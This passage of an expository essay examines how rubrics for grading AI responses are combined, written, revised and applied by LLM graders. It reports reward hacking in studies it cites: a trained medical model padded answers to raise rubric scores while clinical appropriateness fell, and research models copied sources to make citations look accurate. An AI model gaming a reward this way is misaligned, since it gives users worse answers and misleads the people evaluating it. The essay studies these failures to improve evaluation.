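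A response can pass this threshold without the most important item, because no particular item is required, and above the threshold, points still make up for one another. If the lease rubric required any three of the six facts, B would pass and A would fail, the reverse of the result with the gate on the notice period. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights don't capture how serious different errors are. They also checked whether models pass by collecting generic points, such as disclaimers. This was possible in about half the cases, but only about 1% of the responses that reached the threshold did so without any case-specific content.

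### Training with the same criteria and a different rule

Mahmoud and colleagues attributed the decline of their medical model to rubrics that left out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that adding up the criteria was enough to cause much of the harm. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, using a weighted sum of the criteria as the reward. They then scored its answers for "coverage" and "appropriateness". Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score, based on criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on HealthBench's physician consensus criteria, which were not used in training.

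Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for that conversation. One of those criteria is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it could distract the user from seeking care.

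The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

An all-must-hold rule changes how much each improvement raises the score. Suppose a chatbot states the notice period in only 5% of its lease summaries and never gives any of the five minor facts. Under the original sum, learning to include all five would add 5 points per summary. If the six facts formed one all-must-hold group worth 10 points, the same improvement would add only 0.5 points on average (10 × 0.05) until the chatbot also learned to state the notice period.

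The researchers sorted each medical rubric into two to five groups and gave credit for a group only if all its criteria held. One version kept the original wording. Their full method also rewrote each group as a short description ending in a "failure clause", which names a fault that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. They compared these with several other changes:

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
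|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, maximum answer length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, one criterion for appropriateness added | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Original wording, all-must-hold groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Original wording, one mark out of 10 for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
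| Full method | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Full method, partial credit within groups | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Full method, everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third. Since the criteria were the same, the way they were combined must have caused part of the loss. Giving the critical criteria more weight didn't help, and neither did making the answers shorter.

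The results don't show that requiring every criterion to be met is what fixes the problem, though. Partial credit worked about as well, and so did a single mark for the whole list, which involves no strict rule. According to the paper, no criterion earns a reward by itself in any of these versions.

The criteria were also partly at fault. One added criterion required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Including it in the ordinary sum helped almost as much as grouping did. Some improvement was expected because this criterion closely resembles what the physician criteria check, but the result suggests that Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation and this one can both be right.

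Even the full method left the model 17 points below where it started. The paper attributes this to the groups' scores still being added together. That explanation is doubtful, because appropriateness was still only 36.9 when all the criteria were in one group and there was nothing to add. However, the one-group version also gave the model less to learn from, since in about two-thirds of its sets of answers, every answer received the same reward.

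The size of the loss also depends on the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro produced the scores in the table, and its grades agree with physicians' grades slightly less well than physicians' grades agree with one another. With a grader from the same family as the training grader, the measured fall in appropriateness was 8.2 points instead of 28.1, and the grouped criteria appeared to recover about half of it.

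The harm also varied by subject. The two judges who compared answers without a rubric preferred the trained model in at least 98% of the writing comparisons they decided, but in only 76% and 55% of those in dialogue. In medicine they preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the comparisons they decided, and in science they disagreed. A weighted sum therefore seems to do most harm where a model can easily earn points without making the important decision correctly. That fits the editing test, in which just naming an item gained 7.3 points in medicine but had no detectable effect on the reward in writing. The paper does not establish why the writing improved.

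### Why simple sums often beat experts

The best defence of adding up criteria long predates language models. In 1954 Paul Meehl compared experts' predictions with those of fixed formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study he found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors, such as whether they had held a job, and added up the scores. Of 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors, only one committed another crime after release. Of 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. A later review of 136 comparisons found formulas clearly more accurate than experts in 46%, about as accurate in 48%, and clearly less accurate in under 6%.

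The weights often matter surprisingly little. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tried to predict how professors at the University of Oregon would rate graduate students some years after admission. He used an entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college. With equal weights, the total correlated 0.48 with the later ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for weights fitted to the data and tested on other students, and 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings. The committee's figure comes from 23 students, but the general pattern has held up in many other studies.

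Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, scored several features and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula using the doctors' feature scores did. The study is a strong example for the view that experts should be trusted to check criteria but not to give an overall verdict.

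However, Dawes says that sums work well when more of each feature points towards a better outcome, whatever the values of the other features. Lease facts can fail that condition, because each detail added to a four-thousand-word summary makes the notice period harder to find. The prisoners in Burgess's study also hadn't practised raising their totals, whereas a model is trained for months to raise its own.

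Sadler replies that grading differs from prediction. A parole formula can be checked against whether prisoners commit another crime, but no later event reveals an essay's true grade. Teachers therefore have no outcome they can use to choose the weights or to show that the sum was more accurate than the marker's judgment. They could compare the sum with the average of several markers' overall judgments, but that would make those judgments the standard the sum has to match.

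This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks Meehl proved that sums give the right grade. But the contrast is less sharp than Sadler suggests, because Dawes's "outcome" was an average of professors' overall opinions. Some AI responses also have later outcomes of the kind Sadler wants, such as whether a tenant gives notice on time. Dawes adds that a sum can be useful even if nobody can measure the outcome, provided people know which features indicate it. This argument treats the criteria as indicators of something else, so it supports using a sum to estimate quality but not to define it.

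Recht attributes the success of formulas partly to how researchers judge them. If prediction is possible and only the average result counts, a rule based on past averages is hard to beat. Meehl's exception is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. An observer who knows about the leg will predict that Friday better than the formula. A housing charity comparing two chatbots over thousands of leases may reasonably accept a rule that gets such exceptions wrong, but a tenant relying on one summary has more reason to worry about them.

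### Learning the rule from people's verdicts

Developers can fit weights to overall judgments instead of choosing them. In *LLM-Rubric*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) did this for conversations in which a chatbot helped people with Microsoft's cloud software. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation, eight about particular qualities, such as conciseness and the choice of citations, and one about how satisfied the user would be. A small neural network then learned to predict each human judge's satisfaction from those nine answers. Such a network can do more than add points, so it can learn interactions between criteria and something close to a gate, where failing one criterion means a low score overall.

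The team trained the network on 741 ratings of simulated conversations and tested it on 223 real ones, which users had rated for satisfaction from 1 to 4. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the users' ratings, compared with 0.14 for the language model's direct estimate. Asking about separate qualities therefore helped predict the overall verdict, though not very accurately.

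In a more direct test of whether criteria determine the verdict, Hashemi and colleagues gave the network each judge's own answers to the eight specific questions, which largely removed the problem of a bad grader. The correlation rose to 0.72, so the predictions accounted for about half of the variation in satisfaction. The rest could come from qualities the questions missed, the judges' inconsistency, or a way of combining the answers that the network hadn't learned.

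The network also relied on settings for individual judges to predict their verdicts. Without those settings, the correlation in a comparable test fell from 0.35 to 0.20. People who agree about a response's qualities may still weigh them differently, and a single set of weights cannot represent that disagreement.

A developer who fits the weights accepts much of the view that criteria only correlate with quality, because the developer treats people's satisfaction as the standard and keeps whatever combination of criteria predicts it best. The network will use anything that predicts satisfaction, whether or not it is a reason for being satisfied. This is a problem for someone who thinks the criteria define quality and replies that the weights show what each judge means by "good". If careful chatbots use more headings, for example, a network fitted to tenants' ratings could learn to give points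 for headings, and a model trained on its score could then learn to add headings without reading the lease any more carefully.

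## Whether the right criteria can be written in advance

Someone must choose the criteria before anyone can fit weights to people's verdicts. For a rubric to define quality for responses nobody has seen yet, its author must be able to state those criteria beforehand. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, found that experienced developers had trouble doing this.

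In one study, researchers watched nine developers use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks on a language model's output. The model extracted named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria, which the developers could edit, delete or add to. While EvalGen wrote several versions of each check, the developers marked outputs good or bad. EvalGen then kept the versions that best matched the developers' marks.

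Marking the outputs changed what the developers wanted to check. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two, for instance, first marked an output bad if any extracted entity was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. In what Shankar and colleagues call "criteria drift", people work out the criteria they need for grading as they grade.

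### Why this is more than carelessness

These developers hadn't settled their standard, unlike a careless grader, who has one but applies it unevenly and would benefit from paying more attention. The criterion "The entities are proper nouns" leaves open how many exceptions are tolerable, and the developers had no reason to decide until they saw an output where it mattered. All nine had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted "Nike" left out if the tweet said "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" included without the hash sign. One developer twice gave a bad mark to an output only to be consistent with earlier marks, so grading more carefully made the marks a worse guide to the developer's opinion.

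Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before judging outputs. A study of nine developers working on one task for about an hour can't establish that, and the developers' criteria might have settled after a few hundred outputs. Shankar and colleagues doubt this because the developers were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour, and a new model would behave differently. They add that teachers also update rubrics when they discover common errors in students' work.

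Later evidence suggests that people's priorities may be steadier than their overall ratings. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart, and included one idea in both rounds without telling them. The reliability of the overall rating was only 0.59, and one person's rating had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to clearly exceed ordinary inconsistency. But the weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and six other qualities hardly changed. The experimenters had supplied those eight qualities, so the study couldn't show whether people would have added others.

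Zhang and colleagues also tuned an AI system to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. Its apparent improvement disappeared when they corrected for the change in the repeated idea's ratings. That correction is uncertain because the average change was 0.44 points and could have been due to chance.

Revising criteria doesn't always improve them. The developers who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have lowered their standard to match what the model could do. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people assessing chatbot answers became more familiar with the criteria over two rounds, but not necessarily more accurate. They tended to trust answers with more references, whether or not the references were genuine or relevant.

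### Faults an author could find beforehand

Some revisions are needed only because the rubric was badly written. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) classifies such faults in a taxonomy called RIFT. The examples below are modeled on the paper's.

| Group | Fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Subjective language | A summary earns 10 points for being "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
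| Ambiguity | Ungrounded verification | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the grader has no list of correct totals |
| Bundling | Several requirements in one item | One item asks for a clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging summary |
| Under-specification | Missing criteria | The user wants a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
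| Over-specification | Rigid criteria | Code for reading a file must use one particular library |
| Over-specification | Redundant criteria | Three items reward clear writing in different words |
| Misspecification | Hackable criteria | A recommendation earns points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Misspecification | Misaligned criteria | A haiku about winter must contain five academic citations |
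| Miscalibration | Wrong weights | A decision memo earns 5 points for its filename and 1 for the right decision |

The ambiguity and bundling faults make graders inconsistent. The others make the rubric a poor match for the task.

Someone writing a rubric could find most of these faults by rereading it alongside the request. Even the fault called "missing criteria" covers only requirements that the request implies. This supports the view that good criteria can be written in advance, because it suggests that many failures are avoidable. But a rubric with none of these faults could still leave out a merit nobody foresaw, as Sadler argues any list will.

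RIFT's categories of rubric faults came from examples. Experts criticised real rubrics without a prepared list of faults, and the team revised the categories over four rounds, covering 85 rubrics, until further rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault. Even so, the number of categories rose from eight in the version published in April 2026 to nine in the revised paper.

### Asking simulated experts which criteria belong

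To test whether a criterion belongs in a rubric, Aich and colleagues use a panel of simulated experts. GPT-5.5 reads the task and invents five specialists, each with a one-line description. For a review of ambulance crews' cardiac care, they include a medical director and a documentation auditor. Each votes on whether each criterion is essential. If $n$ of $N$ panel members say yes, the criterion's score is

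$$\frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

Four votes out of five give 0.6, and two give −0.2. Lawshe devised this measure in 1975 for panels of people.

If the simulated experts approved of everything, any rubric would get a high score. They therefore also rate how relevant each criterion is to the task's objectives, and rate some decoy criteria in the same way. For the lease rubric, the decoys might be "is well organised", which suits almost any task; "states the mortgage rate", which belongs to a related subject; and "gives the boiling point of water", which is irrelevant. The rubric's own criteria should score clearly higher than the decoys.

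This catches indiscriminate approval, but not a blind spot that all five simulated experts share. One model plays every role, so five votes may be little more than one opinion. Aich and colleagues repeated part of the analysis with three models from other companies and got similar results, but they didn't compare the panel with real specialists. They also examined 60 rubrics written by people. In 10 of the 48 they could score, criteria with higher weights tended to get lower ratings from the panel. They conclude that the rubric writers had put too much weight on less essential criteria. Without a comparison with specialists, it could also be that the writers knew things about the work that GPT-5.5 didn't.

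There is better evidence that the method can detect deliberately planted faults. The team damaged rubrics in eight known ways, and a simple statistical model using the panel's ratings and other measurements identified the kind of damage 75.0% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, asked to name the fault directly, was right 56.7% of the time. But the statistical model had an advantage because it used the difference between each damaged rubric and its original, while Claude saw only one rubric at a time. The measurements can also be misleading. Merging two criteria into one made rubrics worse but raised their relevance score, so a developer who optimised rubrics for relevance could end up with a few criteria that each cover too much.

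### Experts, models and what they read first

Models often choose different criteria than experts do. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, a small open model, to write rubrics for HealthBench conversations, and its rubrics matched the physicians' poorly. Giving the model physicians' rubrics for similar questions improved the match. A poor match doesn't prove the model's criteria were bad, though, since two physicians might also write different rubrics.

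In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same prompts, with rubrics written either by people or by OpenAI's o3-mini. The human rubrics gave better results on seven of nine measures. On AlpacaEval, the win rate was 46.4% with human rubrics and 39.5% with o3-mini's. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, o3-mini's rubrics did slightly better, 36.6% to 36.2%. Newer models might narrow the gap.

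How well a rubric works can depend heavily on what the model reads before writing it. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-120B write rubrics in four ways and use them to pick the best of several responses. The table gives the model's accuracy on three tests.

| How the model wrote the rubric | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|---|
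| From the question alone | 52.3% | 56.5% | 43.3% |
| With one sample response | 64.4% | 67.8% | 52.8% |
| By comparing strong, varied responses | 61.3% | 64.0% | 54.4% |
| With one sample response, in five roles | 74.5% | 74.8% | 57.8% |

Seeing the sample response raised accuracy by 9 to 12 points, even though it was only the model's own attempt at the question. Having the model write criteria separately as a user, a subject expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist raised accuracy further. In one example, a user asks for an analysis of every company on the NASDAQ. A rubric written from a single viewpoint gave points for listing them all, while the criteria written from the five roles gave points for admitting that this is impractical and narrowing the scope.

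In *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), human raters also preferred rubrics written with the answer in view over a fixed list of nine general qualities. Across 240 answers, they gave the tailored rubrics 3.97 out of 5 for relevance and the fixed list 3.33. For coverage of likely faults, the scores were 4.24 and 4.03. The tailored rubrics were also specific to the question, so the experiment can't show how much seeing the answer contributed. A rubric fitted to one answer's faults may also be unfair to use when comparing that answer with another.

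Outside facts also help in writing rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues took them from reference answers. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) took them from web searches. Shao's group trained a small research assistant for 500 steps with different fixed rubrics. The assistant's average score on four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 55.6 with rubrics that a model wrote from memory, and to 56.7 with rubrics that the model wrote after a search. On HealthBench, the rubrics written from memory lowered the score from 37.5 to 34.8.

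### Adding criteria during training

If seeing responses improves a rubric, developers can keep revising it as the model changes. Rezaei and colleagues do this by comparing responses in pairs. For each prompt, their method works as follows:

1. The model in training writes eight responses, and a comparison model writes another eight. The comparison model is either the model before training or its version from the previous step.
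2. Another model reads the responses in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns those differences into weighted criteria, each based on something in one of the responses.
4. After it removes duplicates, about eight new criteria remain.
5. The grader scores the responses on the original and new criteria together, and training continues.

For example, a rubric for a question about testing for carbon dioxide might reward only the statement that limewater turns milky. Two responses could both say this, but one might add the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about acids. After comparing them, the rubric's writer could add a criterion that rewards the useful fact and another that penalizes the irrelevant remark.

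With the previous version as the comparison model, this method raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% with human rubrics alone to 55.0%. Adding a fixed set of general requirements to every human rubric gave 44.4%. Much of the gain may come from longer answers. When AlpacaEval corrected for length, adding new criteria during training gave a small gain over the untrained model, from 28.2% to 30.4%, while training on human rubrics alone gave no gain, at 28.0%.

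Shao and colleagues begin with criteria written after a web search and keep them throughout training. At every step, a model reads the latest responses and the searches behind them, then proposes new criteria. Some reward useful information that a response has found, and others penalise faults, such as copying sources word for word to make citations look accurate. The system drops any new criterion that gives every response the same score, and keeps a limited number of those with the most varied scores. Without these additions, average benchmark performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened as training went on. But the benchmarks used rubrics that people had written or checked beforehand, so the evidence for revising rubrics depends partly on fixed ones.

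A criterion that no longer distinguishes responses may still matter. If every summary states the notice period, that criterion can't help rank the summaries in training, but a summary without the notice period would still be bad. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria on which every response gets full marks and gives the replacements the same number of points. A rubric maintained this way tracks what currently separates the model's responses, so it can't also define a good response.

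Some methods also test the revisions. Like *Rubric Armor*, *Rubricon* (2026) has a model try to satisfy the current rubric and turns the defects in the model's responses into new criteria. It also removes criteria that weak or evasive responses can meet. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) accepts a new criterion only if a response could fail it while meeting all the existing ones, and it rejects changes that don't help in comparing responses.

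### Correcting a definition or making it precise

Suppose the lease rubric's author reads response C, the four-thousand-word summary that got full marks, and then adds a length limit. If the original rubric had defined quality, response C would have been an excellent summary and the rubric would have needed no change. The author must have judged response C by some other standard.

Rezaei and colleagues make a similar assumption in their mathematical argument for adding criteria. They suppose that there is a complete set of true criteria, only some of which are in the rubric, and that the true reward is

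$$U = w_E \cdot f_E + w_I \cdot f_I$$

Here $f_E$ is the grades on criteria in the rubric, $f_I$ is the grades on those it omits, and $w_E$ and $w_I$ are their weights. They prove that the error in each training update has an upper limit proportional to the sum of the omitted criteria's absolute weights. Adding a true criterion lowers that limit. The proof doesn't show that a complete set of criteria exists, but if one does, a revision to the rubric can be right or wrong about what belongs in it.

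Revision can also make a vague standard precise. The developers who settled on "most entities are proper nouns" may have decided a question their standard had left open, rather than discovered something about good extraction. Shankar and colleagues compare this to a court of law, where the criteria never fully settle because new cases keep arriving. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026), which derives criteria from experts' comments, similarly clarifies the boundaries between existing criteria before adding new ones.

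People can make weights precise in the same way. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses a person's choices between responses to rule out sets of weights. If a tenant prefers A, which gives only the notice period, to B, which gives the five minor lease facts, that choice rules out any set that gives the notice period half the total weight or less. Many sets still fit, and the tenant may have no reason to prefer one of them. Sometimes no set fits all of a person's choices. For example, if the tenant prefers a summary with only the deposit to one with only the rent day, but prefers the one with the rent day when both also include the notice period, no fixed weights can match both choices.

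A revision that only makes a standard more precise decides borderline cases and leaves clear ones unchanged. Two people can decide a borderline case differently without either being wrong, as with "#Nike". Rewriting HealthBench's cough-syrup criterion for Japan did more than make it precise, because it prevented a factual error. Response C isn't borderline either, because it buries the notice period, which makes it a poor summary by any reasonable definition of "good summary".

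Someone who thinks criteria define quality can fairly reply that response C was never good by the ordinary, vague standard, and that this standard was the definition all along. But then the written list must match people's judgments in cases they already recognise as good or bad, and it can define quality only where those judgments leave the question open. A company might decide, for instance, that a lease summary of more than 500 words is too long, and its graders could then treat the limit as part of what "acceptable" means.

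Graders also have to regrade earlier responses to apply a new rule fairly, as several developers using EvalGen wanted to do. A developer who revises a rubric during training can't easily do the same, because the old scores have already changed the model.

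## Whether graders apply the criteria or their overall impression

Even when the criteria are well chosen, a rubric score reflects them only if the grader applies them. Sadler described markers who form an overall view of an essay and then raise the criterion scores until the total matches it. Those markers do this deliberately, but graders may also do something similar without noticing, because a good or bad general impression can affect how they rate each separate quality. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) traces the evidence for it in human raters back to Edward Thorndike in 1920.

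### How a halo would flatter a rubric

Suppose a grader reads a friendly, well-organised lease summary, likes it, and ticks "states the size of the deposit" without looking for the figure. If the grader treats most items this way, the rubric score will reflect the grader's overall judgment. If such scores match experts' preferences, they would match about as well had the author replaced the rubric's six facts with six others, because the grader wasn't using the list. Someone who sees the match will probably still credit it to the six facts in the rubric.

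A halo also makes unrelated qualities look related. Let the rating on criterion $j$ be

$$x_j = t_j + h\,g$$

where $t_j$ is how well the response meets the criterion, $g$ is the grader's general impression, and $h$ is the strength of the halo. If all the $t_j$ and $g$ are unrelated and have a variance of 1, the correlation between the ratings on any two criteria is $h^2/(1+h^2)$. Without a halo it is 0, and with $h = 3$ it is 0.9. An analyst who saw such correlations could easily conclude that one underlying trait of the responses had caused them, when the cause was the grader.

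### Whether verdicts follow from the criterion scores

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, checked whether models' overall verdicts follow from their own ratings on separate criteria. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. For each question, the grader compared a response with one from a fixed baseline model. It rated which was better, and by how much, on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. Its instructions were to keep the criteria separate and use no others.

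If the overall verdict comes from the five ratings, some formula should predict it from them. The team tried a weighted sum, then a more flexible formula that included squares and products of pairs of ratings. The table gives the share of the variation in verdicts that neither formula explained.

| Grader | Unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
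| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

The average was about 55%, but some of that may come from graders following their instructions, which also asked them to decide how much each criterion mattered for the particular question. A grader following them could give style more weight for a poem than for a proof, and a single formula for all the questions would not capture that difference. DeepSeek's figures may also be too high, because the team's software failed to read between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek's ratings, depending on the setting, compared with 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's.

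The criteria were also hardly distinct, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs. A halo effect could produce this, but so could real differences between the models that wrote the responses. One group of models ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4, and a much stronger model will usually be both more correct and more complete. Comparing graders with trained people helps to separate the two explanations. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) uses human raters as a baseline to measure halo in models that mark essays.

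If one impression had produced all five ratings and the verdict, the ratings would have predicted the verdict very well, so the unexplained verdicts are not themselves evidence of a halo. GPT-4o-mini's ratings predicted its verdicts fairly well, which could mean that it worked from the criteria or that one impression produced both. DeepSeek's verdicts must have come largely from something its ratings didn't record, or from chance. In both cases the criterion scores are a poor guide to why a response won. For example, the graders rated conciseness separately from the other qualities and then largely ignored it in their verdicts.

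Averaging the verdicts hides most of this. When Feuer and colleagues turned them into a leaderboard, the five criteria explained 99.8% of the differences between models. But a close fit is easy to get with only about a dozen models and five criteria, and we can infer little from it about any single verdict. All the graders date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may follow their instructions better.

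### Grading one criterion at a time

Many developers try to prevent a halo effect, in which the grader's overall impression of a response influences its score on each criterion, by sending one criterion per request. But the grader still reads the whole response each time, so it can form an overall impression.

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested how much this helps. They had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B grade student essays and chatbot responses that people had already graded both as a whole and by separate criteria. Three experts had given each chatbot response an overall rating from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it followed its instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two graders put every pair of responses in the same order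 and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

| How GPT-4o graded the chatbot responses | Agreement with people grading the same way |
|---|---|
| One overall rating | 0.536 |
| Yes-or-no questions, one per request | 0.464 |
| Yes-or-no questions, all in one request | 0.167 |

When GPT-4o answered all the questions together, it tended strongly to answer "yes". Huynh and colleagues attribute the poor result to confirmation bias, in which an early opinion grows stronger as grading continues. But a tendency to say yes differs from a halo effect because it raises the scores of bad responses as well as good ones. Whatever the cause, asking the questions in separate requests helped.

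Even with separate requests, GPT-4o agreed with people no more closely when it used the checklist than when it gave an overall rating. Results for essays were mixed. On one set, GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.437 for the overall score and between 0.362 and 0.497 for separate criteria. On another, it was 0.695 for the overall score and at most 0.673 for any criterion. Splitting a rubric into parts therefore doesn't reliably make a model grade more like a person. Adding examples and background to the essay criteria improved GPT-4o's agreement with people in every comparison.

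The experts' overall ratings of the chatbot responses agreed with their own checklist scores at only 0.534, so they weren't simply counting the instructions a response had followed. The checklist score weighted every instruction equally, which may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o's two scores agreed more closely, at 0.640. That could mean it kept to the criteria more faithfully than the experts, or that it relied more on a single impression.

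### Edits that should change the verdict

A more direct test is to change a response and see whether the grader notices. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a valid grader must satisfy two conditions. Its verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the quality in question alone, and should change when an edit alters that quality. In symbols,

$$S = P\big(J(x) = J(Tx)\big) \text{ for harmless edits } T, \qquad R = P\big(J(x) \ne J(Tx)\big) \text{ for edits } T \text{ that matter}$$

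Here $J(x)$ is the grader's verdict on a text $x$, and $Tx$ is the edited text. Neither $S$ nor $R$ limits the other. For example, a grader that gives every lease summary 5 out of 10 has a perfect $S$ of 1 but an $R$ of 0.

The quality they tested was whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. Suppose a study supports the claim that a drug may reduce pain in adults over 60. Changing "adults over 60" to "all adults" makes the claim cover more people, and deleting "may" makes it more certain. Three people read 478 pairs of original and edited claims without knowing which was which, and the team kept an edit only if most of them agreed about its effect. Seven models from different companies then graded the claims, with these results:

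| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the format | No | 2.9% |
| Changes the level of formality | No | 5.3% |
| Reorders the clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Extends the claim to another field | Yes | 44.5% |
| Strengthens a quantifier, such as "some" to "all" | Yes | 44.5% |
| Drops the conditions of the study | Yes | 37.9% |
| Turns one observation into a general fact | Yes | 35.8% |
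| Widens the population | Yes | 29.9% |
| Adds an intensifier, such as "substantially" | Yes | 23.5% |
| Removes a hedge, such as "may" | Yes | 21.0% |

$S$ averaged 0.945 and $R$ averaged 0.319. The best grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that mattered, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, after 9.3%.

These figures depend partly on how the team defined a verdict. The models gave numerical grades, and the team chose a cut-off for each model that kept its verdict steady on at least 90% of harmless edits. A model could therefore lower its grade in response to an edit, but by too little to cross the cut-off. Several of the models were also small and cheap, and the edits tested only one quality. The low $R$ therefore doesn't predict how often a leading model would miss an absent notice period, but it shows that a very steady grader can miss most of what it should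 be grading. Fan and Yoon's deletion test found the same weakness with rubric criteria, as graders kept giving credit after the required content was removed.

### Why high agreement is weak evidence

Developers usually test a grader by comparing its verdicts with existing labels, as OpenAI did with physicians' judgments for HealthBench. Chen and colleagues tested how many labels a program could match without understanding the text, using simple predictors based only on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. These predictors picked the labelled winner between 54.7% and 67.4% of the time on four public collections of paired responses, compared with 50% for guessing.

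The highest figure was for MT-Bench, whose labels are people's votes. Perhaps voters partly preferred certain surface features, or perhaps the better responses happened to have them. RewardBench, another of the collections, tried to keep length from revealing which response was preferred by restricting how long the preferred responses could be. As a result, picking the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time.

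A grader that agrees with MT-Bench's voters 70% of the time therefore does only slightly better than a program that judges by surface features and can't follow an argument. Agreement of 90% would be better evidence, since surface features alone produce much lower agreement. But a grader could still reach 90% by using a shortcut that works only on MT-Bench, such as rewarding headings.

Agreement between repeated runs is even weaker evidence that a grader applies the criteria, because a grader that gives every response 5 out of 10 is perfectly consistent. Two different models may also agree because they rely on the same shortcut.

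### What steadies a grader

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) presents the best case for explicit rubrics. Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and had two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answer them at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times. Differences between the answers accounted for 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between the graders accounted for only 0.2%. Blank answers always got zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

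The graders don't seem to have rewarded length for its own sake. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, but Claude's answers were 2.3 times as long as Luna's and scored about the same on average.

Lin, however, uses "rubric" to mean the official answer as well as the criteria. Lin removed them in turn for 12 of the questions to find out which mattered. Reliability here is the share of variation in scores that comes from the answers being graded and not from the graders.

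| What the graders had | Reliability |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference. When the official answer was also removed, reliability fell sharply and scores rose by 7.4 percentage points. Graders could still tell answers apart on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out for themselves, but they did much worse on questions where they needed the official answer to know what was right.

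This limits what the study can show about most AI rubrics, since developers use them mainly where no official answer exists. The essays in Lin's experiment are the closest to that case, and the graders gave all six writers nearly the same marks, with or without a detailed rubric. Either the essays were equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart, and the study can't show which because no human marked the essays.

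A model answer can also mislead a grader. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), an LLM marking students' proofs sometimes gave lower marks to solutions that took a very different approach from the instructor's.

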